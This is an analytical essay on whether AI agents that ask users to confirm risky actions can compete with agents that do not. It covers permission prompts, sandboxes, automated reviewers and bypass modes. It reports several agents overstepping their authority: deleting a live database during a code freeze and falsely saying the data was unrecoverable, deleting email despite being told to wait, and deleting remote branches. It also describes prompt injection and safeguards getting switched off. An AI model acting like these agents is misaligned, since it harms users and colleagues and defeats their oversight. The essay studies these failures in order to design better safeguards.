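# Can AI agents that make users stop and check survive competition from agents that do not?

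## What agent friction is and what it is meant to prevent

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, operate other software. The model picks a tool and an instruction for it, the program carries out the instruction, and the model reads the result and picks the next step. This cycle often repeats many times without user input. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files on a developer's computer and run commands there. Other agents search a user's mailbox, draft and send email, or steer a web browser. OpenAI (2026), describing how it governs Codex internally, noted that such tasks "previously required direct human execution". Use has spread quickly among programmers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using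 agents and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

Friction is any step requiring the user's time or thought that an agent product puts between the user's request and the agent's action. Examples include a dialog box with "allow" and "deny" buttons, a ten-second wait, and a requirement to type an item's name before the agent deletes it.

Most of what an agent does is easy to reverse. If it spoils a file in a project that keeps earlier versions, the user can restore one. But an email cannot be unsent, and a password published on a public website must be treated as stolen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale for grading harm in recorded sessions, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores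 10. Some of the worst effects are also hard to notice. A developer who reads every line an agent writes can still miss a command that deleted data because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it may leave no trace in the code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of agent misbehaviour whose entries include an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster and an attempt to restructure a production database. Both are examples of overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, even if meant to help. In each case the model understood roughly what the user wanted but was overeager. Anthropic lists three other causes of dangerous actions. The agent may mistake a shared resource for a private one. An attacker may plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may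 pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

### Why products ask, and how asking wears out

Claude Code originally needed the user's approval for every file write and every command, defaults that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls "purposefully conservative." One reason to ask is that the agent may not know what the user knows. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that users cannot list in advance every permission a task will need, because new sub-goals turn up along the way, and that requests often leave out the facts that make an action safe or unsafe. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on what this user keeps there, and even a better model would not know that unless someone told it.

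A question protects only someone who reads it. Three habits get in the way, and they are easy to run together.

Complacency means checking a system less than its real error rate warrants, because it has usually been right or seems protected. So a person who rarely checks a system that rarely fails may be using their time sensibly. People also tend to monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as they usually are after handing work to an agent.

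Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many permission prompts, each a request to allow or deny one proposed action before it runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that one instruction to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of prompts. By the fortieth, the person may answer before reading the prompt.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected, as when a driver follows other cars more closely after fitting better brakes. A developer who trusts that a prompt will appear before anything terrible happens may give the agent vaguer instructions or access to a live database. The check can then work as intended and still leave the user no safer, because the user is taking more risk.

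Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Some of this is surely reasonable triage, since many actions are trivial, but a survey cannot separate triage from complacency.

### One request, seven designs

Another entry in Anthropic's log involves Git, a system programmers commonly use to record every version of a project. A branch is a separate line of work, and branches exist both on each developer's machine (local) and on a server the team shares (remote). A user told an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them from the server. A colleague who still has a copy of a lost branch can restore it, but if the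 server held the only copy, the work may be gone for good.

Suppose first that the product shows a permission prompt for every action. The user sees a line of text, such as "git push origin --delete" followed by a string of branch names, above some buttons. Only the words "push" and "origin" (Git's customary name for the shared server) show that the deletion will affect other people. Answering takes a few seconds and breaks the user's concentration. The danger is that a user who has already approved thirty harmless commands will approve this one too. Wang and colleagues observe that a single raw command line is the most common kind of prompt and among the least informative. Many products add an "always allow" button, and a tired user who presses it also approves the next deletion.

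Standing rules let people make the decision earlier and more calmly. A rule that denies any command deleting remote branches would stop the agent without interrupting the user, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* specifies that deny rules in Claude Code apply in every mode. But somebody has to think of the rule before the accident. Rules that match the text of a command can also miss the same action done another way, such as through a script, and a broad rule allowing all Git commands would permit the deletion. Users can instead write "never delete remote branches" in a plain-language instruction file that the agent reads at the start of a session, but Wang and colleagues scathingly compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave.

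With plan approval, the agent lists its steps before taking any of them, and the user approves or rejects the whole plan. For example, the agent might propose to find branches untouched for six months, then delete them locally and on the server. Reading a plan takes longer than reading a permission prompt, but the user only does it once, and the worrying steps are in plain English. Users do seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap is suggestive at best, since users may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. A plan that only says "remove stale branches" would also leave the user no better informed than before.

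A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one that the operating system enforces. By default, Codex can write only inside the current project and has no network access, and even within the project Git's own records are read-only. Deleting a branch on the server requires the network, so the agent must ask the user first, while ordinary work inside the boundary goes on without prompts. But a lot of ordinary work needs the network too, and each new capability needs configuring. A user who gets tired of this and switches network access on also removes the obstacle to deleting the branch. A sandbox also doesn't protect systems that it allows the agent to change. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the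 agent write access to live systems during a development task.

In automated review, a second model allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions in the user's place. Anthropic gives the branch deletion as a case its reviewer would block, since the request was vague, the action was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. OpenAI's *Auto-review* likewise lists destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among those its reviewer should stop. The user may notice nothing, or may read afterwards that the agent tidied the local branches and left the server alone. The review uses a little computing and adds a short delay. The reviewer may also mistake a loosely related remark for consent. Anthropic found its own reviewer doing this, for example when it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes offered for merging)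 as permission to overwrite shared history.

Bypass mode is a vendor-supplied setting that runs an agent's actions without asking the user or having a reviewer check them. A user who asks for old branches to be deleted sees only a report that they are gone, even if one held a month of a colleague's work. Vendors are open about the danger. The Codex option that removes both sandbox and approvals has "dangerously" in its name (and "yolo" as its alias), and Anthropic recommends its equivalent only for isolated machines. Nonetheless, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode as of June 2026. Claude Code keeps a few checks in this mode, including deny rules, any rule by which the user has told it always to ask, and a prompt before some catastrophic file deletions, though the user can turn that prompt off.

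Complacency-resistant design tries to add friction that users cannot get past by habit alone. For the branches, the product might require the user to type the name of the shared repository before the deletion runs, or hold the deletion for ten minutes with a button to cancel. It might also ask which of the listed branches contain work that exists nowhere else. This question is a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes the user reason about a proposal before accepting it. A simpler version prompts only before actions that cannot be undone, like this one, so that prompts are rare enough to notice. All of these ask more of the user at the moment of decision, but each can lose its effect in a different way. People paste the name, wait out the delay in another window, or guess at the answer. Rare prompts depend on the product recognising which actions cannot be undone, and a delete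 command in an unfamiliar tool may not look like one.

GitHub, the largest host of shared Git repositories, already offers something close to such a gate on the server side. Its proof of presence feature lets enterprise customers require members to log in again or pass a multi-factor challenge before taking high-impact actions. A reflexive click will not get past it, but it establishes only that a person is there. Someone can enter a security code without having thought about the branches.

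### What commercial agents offer

Real products combine several of these designs. Wang and colleagues catalogued 21 production agents as of April 2026 and found limits on scope (such as sandboxes and folder restrictions) in 16 of them, approval at run time in 15, and written rules in 14. Claude Code and Codex had all three. Depending on the product, users asked for approval could answer yes or no, choose "always allow", or edit the command before approving it. Cursor let administrators require a stronger confirmation for some actions. The catalogue lists no product that made users type a name, wait for a set time, or answer questions about consequences. Permissions also tended to widen during a session, because products made it easy to expand them and only two gave users any way to narrow them.

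One of Wang and colleagues' main findings is out of date. They found no production system that relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent, and took this as a sign that the industry had learned to keep a person in the loop. But Anthropic had released its automated reviewer as a research preview on 24 March 2026, and OpenAI followed in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents automated review as an alternative to both frequent approvals and no oversight. Wang and colleagues also reported that nobody had shipped approval that adapts to risk, letting safe actions run and asking about the rest. On 26 October, GitHub (2026) made a version of this generally available for its Copilot agent, in which a model approves the requests it classes as clearly safe and sends the others to the user.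 Under that design, the user should see the branch deletion as one of only a few prompts, unless the model classes it as clearly safe.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and found that they tended either to prompt the user constantly or to let a model decide, with little user control over how it did so. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot offered a setting called "Needs approval", but sometimes created an email draft without asking even when that setting was on. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Such a failure may lead to risk compensation,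 in which users take less care because they expect the agent to ask first.

Their description of the defaults also quickly went out of date. When they ran their tests, Claude and Codex asked the user by default, and automated review in Codex was off unless the user turned it on. Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In current versions of Claude Code, a model reviews actions by default in new terminal sessions, and users who want to be asked have to opt in.

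Within five months, one leading product went from offering automated review as an experiment to making it the default. Another vendor could do the opposite and require users to type a confirmation before the agent deletes any remote branch. Its users would have to do this every time they cleaned up their branches, but would benefit only on the rare occasions when the agent had picked the wrong ones. Users of rival products would never have to do it. What happens to a vendor whose friction protects users but also annoys them?

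## The case that friction is sound safety engineering

Whether users will tolerate friction matters only if friction is worth having. Its defenders think it is worth having at a few points, and they argue for it much as an engineer argues for a guard on a machine.

The argument for friction begins with irreversible actions. Users can correct some of an agent's mistakes afterwards, but others are permanent, and nobody can list all of those in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so no test before release can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. Checking the finished work is too late for an email that has already gone out, so the user has to check such actions just before the agent takes them.

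An agent may be wrong about what the user wants. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a benchmark that Zhiping Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. It gives agents 286 everyday tasks, each with an authorised and an unauthorised way to proceed. Across 6,864 runs with four recent models, agents overreached in 19.2%. Zhang's team chose situations known to lead agents to overreach, so this figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Two other findings better support the case for friction. Success at the tasks did not correlate with staying within the user's authority, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce overreach. Four models of one generation are weak evidence for a forecast, but they give little reason to expect that more capable agents will overreach less.

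Wang and colleagues doubt that a second model could catch the first one's mistakes, partly because an attacker's text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the reviewer. Their stronger reason is that only the user knows some of the relevant facts, such as whether "old branches" was meant to include those on the server. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised their success on underspecified programming tasks by up to 74%. But users often don't know what a command will do, so a useful barrier has to show them its effects.

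These steps support the fairly modest conclusion that an agent should stop for a real human decision when an action is irreversible and the user's intention is uncertain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), one of several recently proposed frameworks for handing tasks to agents, would require agents to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action.

 

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Rules block the worst actions and allow trivial ones, and a person decides the rest. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) is a working example, a platform where scientists use agents to run large computing jobs. By default, its agents can read logs freely but must ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

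The barrier also has to work when the agent has gone wrong. Vendors often compare an approval prompt to the one-time code a bank sends to a customer's phone. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) derives two conditions from this comparison. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. A request to "reply yes to continue" in the agent's own chat fails because anyone who can write in that chat can answer it. If the agent writes the text of the prompt, the user approves a description that may not match the action. And if an approval names only a session or a tool, the agent can reuse it for a different action.

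### Why the barrier must resist habit

A prompt could meet all of these conditions and still achieve nothing if the user clicks "allow" without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues explain this with the familiar distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People make routine decisions with the fast kind and do not easily switch to the slow kind halfway through a task. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," drawing on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the worse prepared the operator is for the rare failure.

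This is why defenders of friction want more than a yes/no button. Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other steps, asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, asking them at high-stakes moments what assumption their approval rests on, and planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether they catch them. They also worry that if a developer treats each approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may push the agent towards plans that are easy to skim. It takes experiments to tell whether any of the proposed steps makes people catch more errors.

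Defenders of friction admit that users may dislike it. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, cognitive forcing functions could reduce reliance on bad advice but often made systems harder to use. Defenders argue that designers should weigh this drawback against the benefit and reduce it where possible. Wang and colleagues offer web browsers as a precedent. Users once clicked through most warnings about insecure sites, and some people concluded that browsers should drop the warnings. Researchers instead simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic. After that, more users heeded the warnings.

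The same approach suggests removing prompts from harmless actions, where they annoy users without protecting them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, warns that users abandon an agent with too many approval prompts, and recommends presenting five file changes together rather than one by one. It also recommends that developers consider dropping the prompt for any type of action that users always approve. A defender of friction should reject this last recommendation for irreversible actions, because two hundred approved deletions in a row could mean either that all of them were safe or that the user had stopped reading the prompts.

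### What 290 reports of damaged files contain

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 products, led by Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a flaw without demonstrated impact. The team labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

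They sorted the causes into those from the model, the harness (the program that carries out the model's instructions) and the user's review. One report can have several causes.

| Source of the problem | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | Wrong action | 130 |
| | Instructions not followed | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness (218) | Guardrail failure | 147 |
| | Fixed rules that did not suit the task | 130 |
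| User review (105) | Automatic approval | 80 |
| | Uninformative prompt | 31 |

Nobody knows whether a prompt would have stopped the actions in the 80 cases of automatic approval, and people who switch prompts off are presumably quick to click "allow". Zhong and colleagues blame the prompts, arguing that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The 31 reports of uninformative prompts are another reason to doubt that a prompt would have helped. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

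The collection has a bias against friction as well. People post about deleted home directories but rarely about reading a prompt and clicking "deny". So we can learn from the reports how prompts fail, but not how often they work or how often agents cause harm.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the user's disk. It holds the agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command so that the agent can return to an earlier state. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo the reading of a secret such as a password, so when the agent tries to open a sensitive file that no rule yet covers, YoloFS stops it and asks the user. The prompt names the file and the operation, and the agent cannot answer it.

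Researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal (one deployment script deleted the source folder), but the changes were still in the staging area, where a user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with no loss of success, though Codex with its sandbox also needed only 0.4. A program answered the prompts in these tasks, choosing "allow" whenever it could. The results therefore support the claim that fewer prompts are enough to get the work done, but they don't show whether people would answer them better.

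### Two deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the software platform Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles, and counts eleven warnings in capital letters telling the agent not to make changes. But Replit had no way to enforce the freeze, and according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin complained that the agent broke it again two days after he began posting about the deletion. The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and restored it.

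The incident shows that an agent can ignore an instruction, even one written in capitals. A product that required confirmation before running destructive commands on live data would have prompted Lemkin, who knew whether they should run. But he might not have read the prompt, since by SaaStr's account he had spent more than 100 hours on the project. Replit also responded mainly with measures other than prompts. It separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan. The agent's false claim about recovery does support one of the defenders' design rules, because if the agent had written the text of a confirmation prompt, that text could have contained mistakes too.

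In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to," but it started deleting emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which she asks at 6:00 PM what it is doing and writes "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the commands keep running. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

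Yue said that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction, in which the program condenses earlier parts of a session to fit the model's limited memory, and that her instruction was lost in the process. When she asked the agent afterwards, it replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, which fits poorly with her explanation. But an agent's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and Zhong and colleagues found 28 other reports in which instructions were lost from the agent's working memory. They note that a better model alone cannot solve the problem, because it cannot follow an instruction it no longer has.

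"Ask first" was therefore a request to the model, and OpenClaw had a separate mechanism for enforcing such a rule. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), in a version dated two days before Yue's posts, compares this mechanism to a safety interlock. A command runs on the user's machine only if the policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, optionally, the user approves it. Another version of *Exec approvals* gives running without prompts as the default, and it is unclear how Yue had configured her copy. Her case is therefore weak evidence of how well enforced prompts work, but it illustrates complacency well. In a reply quoted by Futurism's *Safety Last*, she called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had grown overconfident after weeks of success on a test inbox. Defenders of friction conclude that the barrier should not depend on the user staying wary. A sceptic might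 add that a user this confident could well have switched the barrier off.

### Would backups and narrower access be enough?

Lemkin got his data back, and the commands in Yue's screenshot were meant to move mail to the trash, where most services keep it for a while. One could therefore object that both users needed backups and an agent with less access, and that a prompt would have been a poor substitute. Replit's repairs fit this view, as do some of Zhong and colleagues' figures. Of the cases where they knew whether the user could recover, 31% were easy to fix, often with a single Git command, and many of the permanent losses involved files that nobody had backed up.

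Defenders of friction can accept most of this. A backup, unlike a prompt, works even if the user is asleep. But it only restores data. It cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's medical history to a stranger, retrieve a message from someone else's inbox, or recover money that a recipient refuses to return. In one of the real cases behind Zhang's benchmark, an agent that had permission to read a developer forum posted a reply there under the user's name, making sensitive code public, and restoring the user's files would not have reversed that.

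Narrower access would have prevented that post. It helps less when the risky action is the agent's job, because an agent that answers email must be able to send it, and one that pays invoices must be able to move money. Even people who favour approval gates disagree about where to put them in such cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires approval before an agent sends money or publishes anything, but lets it send email and notify the user, on the grounds that email is recoverable. Email is recoverable only if the mail service delays delivery, and that delay is also friction.

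In the reports of incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83% of the operations overwrote or deleted files, and only 17% leaked secrets. For coding agents, most of the reported damage is therefore a reason to build better undo first and then add gates for what remains. But the study covered only files on users' own machines, so it would not include an agent that paid the wrong supplier or emailed the wrong client. As people hand agents more of this work, the user's last chance to object will more often come before the agent acts.

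## The case that heavy friction is futile and paternalistic

Opponents of heavy friction mostly accept that agents do damage, but they object to the remedy on two grounds. They think prompts burden users more than they help, and may even make them less safe. They also think a competent adult who knows about a risk should be free to take it. Better prompts could answer the first objection but not the second, because even a safeguard that works perfectly can be an imposition.

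### Why users may be right to ignore security advice

The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who choose weak passwords and click past warnings are sensibly rejecting advice that takes more effort than it is worth, though security experts have long blamed laziness or ignorance. An attack usually harms only a few people, but advice on avoiding it takes time from everyone who follows it.

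Suppose a share p of users suffers harm H from some attack each year, and following the advice lowers that share by Δp. The advice then saves each user an average of Δp × H a year, so users benefit only if the effort of following it for a year is worth less than that. Herley thought experts usually asked only whether advice reduced the risk at all, as if users' time had no value.

In his examples, precautions save users time only if they are very quick. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average user loses six minutes a year. Even advice that stopped every such attack would have to take less than a second a day to follow to save time overall. Phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up a password, hit an estimated 0.37% of users a year. At ten hours per victim, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Someone who spent one minute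 a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from phishing.

Herley was equally critical of browsers' warnings about faulty security certificates, and found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. This weakens the browser precedent that defenders of friction cite. Redesigned warnings persuaded more people to turn back, but users gain nothing by turning back from a safe site.

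He thought most of the advice did some good, but he wanted experts to retire what was out of date, prioritize the rest, and direct it to people actually at risk. He praised a programme that replaced discovered phishing pages with a lesson about phishing, so only people who had just followed a bad link spent time on it. A prompt that appears only when an agent is about to permanently delete something has the same advantage.

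### What a prompt has to save

Nobody knows how much the average user loses to agents in a year, but one can reverse Herley's test to calculate how large the losses would have to be to justify prompts.

A developer who answers 60 prompts a day at 8 seconds each, 220 days a year, spends about 29 hours a year on them. If the developer's time is worth $100 an hour, that costs about $2,933. If checking stops 13.6% of disasters, which is the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in an experiment by Anthropic, the prompts save more than they cost only when disasters would otherwise cost this developer more than $2,933 ÷ 0.136, or about $21,600, in an average year.

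If the product instead asks only before actions that look irreversible, 3 times a day, and the developer, who sees few prompts, catches 60% of disasters, answering costs about $147 a year and the threshold falls to about $244. The table varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Prompts a day | Seconds each | Disasters caught | Yearly cost of answering | Yearly loss at which prompts pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
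| 60 | 8 | 13.6% | $2,930 | $21,600 |
| 60 | 8 | 60% | $2,930 | $4,890 |
| 3 | 8 | 13.6% | $147 | $1,080 |
| 3 | 8 | 60% | $147 | $244 |
| 3 | 60 | 60% | $1,100 | $1,830 |

If a typical disaster costs $1,000, or ten hours of work, the developer would have to face about 22 a year to justify the 60 prompts, but only one every four years to justify the three prompts.

The 60% catch rate is an optimistic guess. But most of the gap comes from the number of prompts, which differs by a factor of 20, while the catch rate differs by a factor of about 4. Even if people read rare prompts no more carefully than frequent ones, the threshold would be only $1,080. A product will also fail to recognise some irreversible actions. If it missed half of the disasters, the developer would catch 30% overall and the threshold would double to about $490, still far below $21,600.

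The last row of the table is relevant to complacency-resistant design, in which a user who has to type a repository's name or answer a question might need a minute instead of 8 seconds. With 3 prompts a day, each could take nearly twelve minutes before the threshold rose to that of the 60 quick ones. Herley's argument is therefore compatible with quite slow prompts, provided they are rare.

It leaves much less room for frequent prompts, and 8 seconds may underestimate the time each one takes. In a comment on *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, a forum post from January 2026, one user complained that Claude Code asked for permission 100 times an hour. Reading each request for 8 seconds would take more than 13 minutes of every hour, and this user admitted approving them without looking closely. A prompt can also break the user's concentration and leave the agent idle. If that added a minute to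 each of the 60 prompts, the threshold would rise from $21,600 to about $183,000.

A single failure by an agent can, however, destroy more than a single phishing attack. Herley complained that experts frightened users with the worst case when the average case was mild, but the average includes the worst case, weighted by its probability. Suppose that each year one developer in 500 would lose a database worth $1 million. The average loss is then $2,000 per developer, even though 499 see no harm and might conclude that prompts are pointless. That would justify 3 prompts a day, even at a minute each, but it is less than a tenth of what would justify the 60.

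### How friction can make users less safe

Under Herley's test, an ineffective prompt wastes users' time. According to the displacement argument, it can also increase harm, because annoyed users get rid of more protection than the prompt gave them.

Trębacz and colleagues, who introduced OpenAI's automated reviewer, describe three ways approval prompts fail in Codex. Some users switch to Full Access, which removes both the prompts and the sandbox. Others write standing rules that are far too broad. In OpenAI's own internal traffic, a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it can write. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. A third group keeps the prompts but approves commands they do not understand.

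Prompts do net harm if they lead too many users to switch off every safeguard. Suppose a sandbox alone halves an agent's damage, from 200 units a year to 100, and prompts stop 13.6% of the remaining damage for users who keep both. If more than about 12% of users respond to the prompts by switching everything off, total damage rises above 100, and the product would have been safer with only the sandbox. If the prompts stopped 60% of the remaining damage, up to 37% of users could switch everything off and the product would still be safer than with the sandbox alone. Fewer users would probably do so if the prompts were rare.

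In their collection of file accidents, Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. They also note that when a sandbox blocks ordinary work, products repeatedly offer to rerun the command outside it, until some users disable the sandbox altogether.

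It is harder to tell how much of this is due to friction. OpenAI had an interest in promoting its automated reviewer when it published its list, and nobody seems to have compared similar users who faced different numbers of prompts. Some people who use bypass mode would surely have chosen it even with fewer prompts. The broad rules are better evidence, because users have little reason to write a rule that always allows Python except to avoid prompts about it.

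The engineer Jim Fisher goes further in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, named after the flag that puts Claude Code in bypass mode, where it acts without asking for approval. Fisher writes that after approving a handful of harmless scripts, he is in effect already in bypass mode, except that he has to sit at the keyboard. He imagines two colleagues, Bob, who approves every action, and Alice, who uses the flag. Bob worries him more, because his caution suggests that his machine holds credentials he would not trust the agent with, and one day he will approve a harmful action by mistake. Companies limit what employees' accounts can do rather than read every script they run, and Fisher would limit agents' accounts in the same way.

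This is good advice about credentials, but Fisher overestimates Alice's caution by assuming that the flag forces her to restrict the agent's access. She can use the flag on a machine full of passwords, and Zhong and colleagues' 80 reports of automatic approval suggest that many people do something like this. Narrower access also helps little when the risky action is the agent's job.

Confirmation prompts can still prevent harm when the user checks each one. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and ran five current models on them. Some of the rebuilt incidents included a confirmation step, with a simulated user who approved only actions that the task called for. With that step in place, none of the five models caused harm. Real users get tired, so this result is an upper bound on what they could achieve. But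 it suggests that the weakness lies in the user's limited attention, which a designer can use more carefully, rather than in asking for confirmation.

### When protection becomes paternalism

A user might accept all of this and still object to being protected. The classic source for this objection is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin starts from this principle in *Paternalism*.

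Dworkin proposes three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*. Applied to agents, they mean that a vendor treats a user paternalistically if its friction interferes with the user's liberty or autonomy, the user has not consented to the friction, and the vendor adds it only to make the user better off.

An ordinary permission prompt barely meets the condition about liberty, because the user can press "allow" and can usually turn the prompts off. It is closer to what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a nudge, a way of presenting choices that steers people without forbidding any option or making it much more burdensome. Sixty prompts a day stretch that definition, since they take up 29 hours of the user's time a year. A compulsory ten-minute wait before every deletion plainly interferes with the user's liberty.

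Whether such interference is justified depends partly on what the user knows. Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge when there is no time or way to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold the man back only long enough to find out whether he knew about the damage, and would let him cross if he knew and still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

An agent that prompts well treats the user as a soft paternalist would treat the man at the bridge. The developer who asked for old branches to be deleted may not realise that the command will also delete them from the team's server. Explaining this and waiting for an answer respects the developer's own aim. After an informed "yes", it would be hard paternalism to refuse only because the developer may regret it, or to keep asking in the hope of a different answer.

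The case for leaving users alone is strongest for someone like André Flitsch, a developer who runs Claude Code in bypass mode inside a container, an environment isolated from the rest of his computer. "If Claude nukes everything, it nukes a disposable box," he writes. He is a competent adult who has taken a sensible precaution, and the flag he typed warned him of the risk by including the word "dangerously". Showing him a prompt as well seems to add only delay.

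Most users of the flag have consented only to a general risk. According to Composio's *Claude Code's --dangerously-skip-permissions*, Claude Code saves the user's acceptance of the bypass warning, so the warning normally appears only once. A person who accepted it in January knows that an agent can do damage, but doesn't know that this afternoon's script will delete a folder of tax records, and so hasn't agreed to that deletion.

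The forum post *--dangerously-skip-permissions* accepts that people may risk all their own files if they explicitly agree to the risk. But it warns that agents keep becoming more capable, and that people who never revisit a habit can drift into dangers they would have refused at the outset. A soft paternalist could reasonably repeat the warning when the agent gains access to something new, which would be far less often than at every command.

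Friction that one user needs may be a nuisance to another who doesn't. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) addresses this with "asymmetric paternalism", which favours measures that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to careful people. If a share p of users would otherwise make a mistake and each gains B from the measure, while each of the others loses C, the measure does more good than harm when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C. The approach appeals to people who dislike regulation because it keeps C small, so careful people have little to complain about even if nobody knows exactly how common mistakes are.

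On the assumed figures above, 3 prompts a day would cost a careful developer $147 a year and 60 would cost $2,930, so only rare prompts can pass as asymmetric paternalism. The few prompts left in Claude Code's bypass mode are rare, and Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* reports that a few more actions have needed approval there since 16 November. Hardly anyone wants an agent to delete their home directory, so a prompt before doing so costs careful users almost nothing.

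### Who loses when an agent goes wrong

So far this section has considered only risks to the user. But agents also harm employers, customers and strangers, and preventing harm to others is not paternalism. Mill's harm principle expressly allows it. A user who says "it's my risk" has a good argument only to the extent that the user is the one who would be harmed.

| Typical harm | Who mainly bears it | Does the charge of paternalism fit? |
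|---|---|---|
| Personal files, photos or email deleted | The user | Yes, if the user understands the risk |
| The user's own money sent to the wrong account | The user | Yes, if the user understands the risk |
| Shared code or a company database deleted | Employer and colleagues | No |
| Company secrets leaked, or a promise made in its name | Employer | No |
| Customer records lost or leaked | Customers, and the company | No |
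| An outside system entered without permission | Strangers | No |

Harms to the user are common and sometimes severe. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew whether the user could recover the data, the user lost all of it in 23% and some of it in another 17%. These harms are good reasons to warn people and to make backups automatic, but they do not entitle a vendor to overrule someone who has understood the warning and would rather work quickly.

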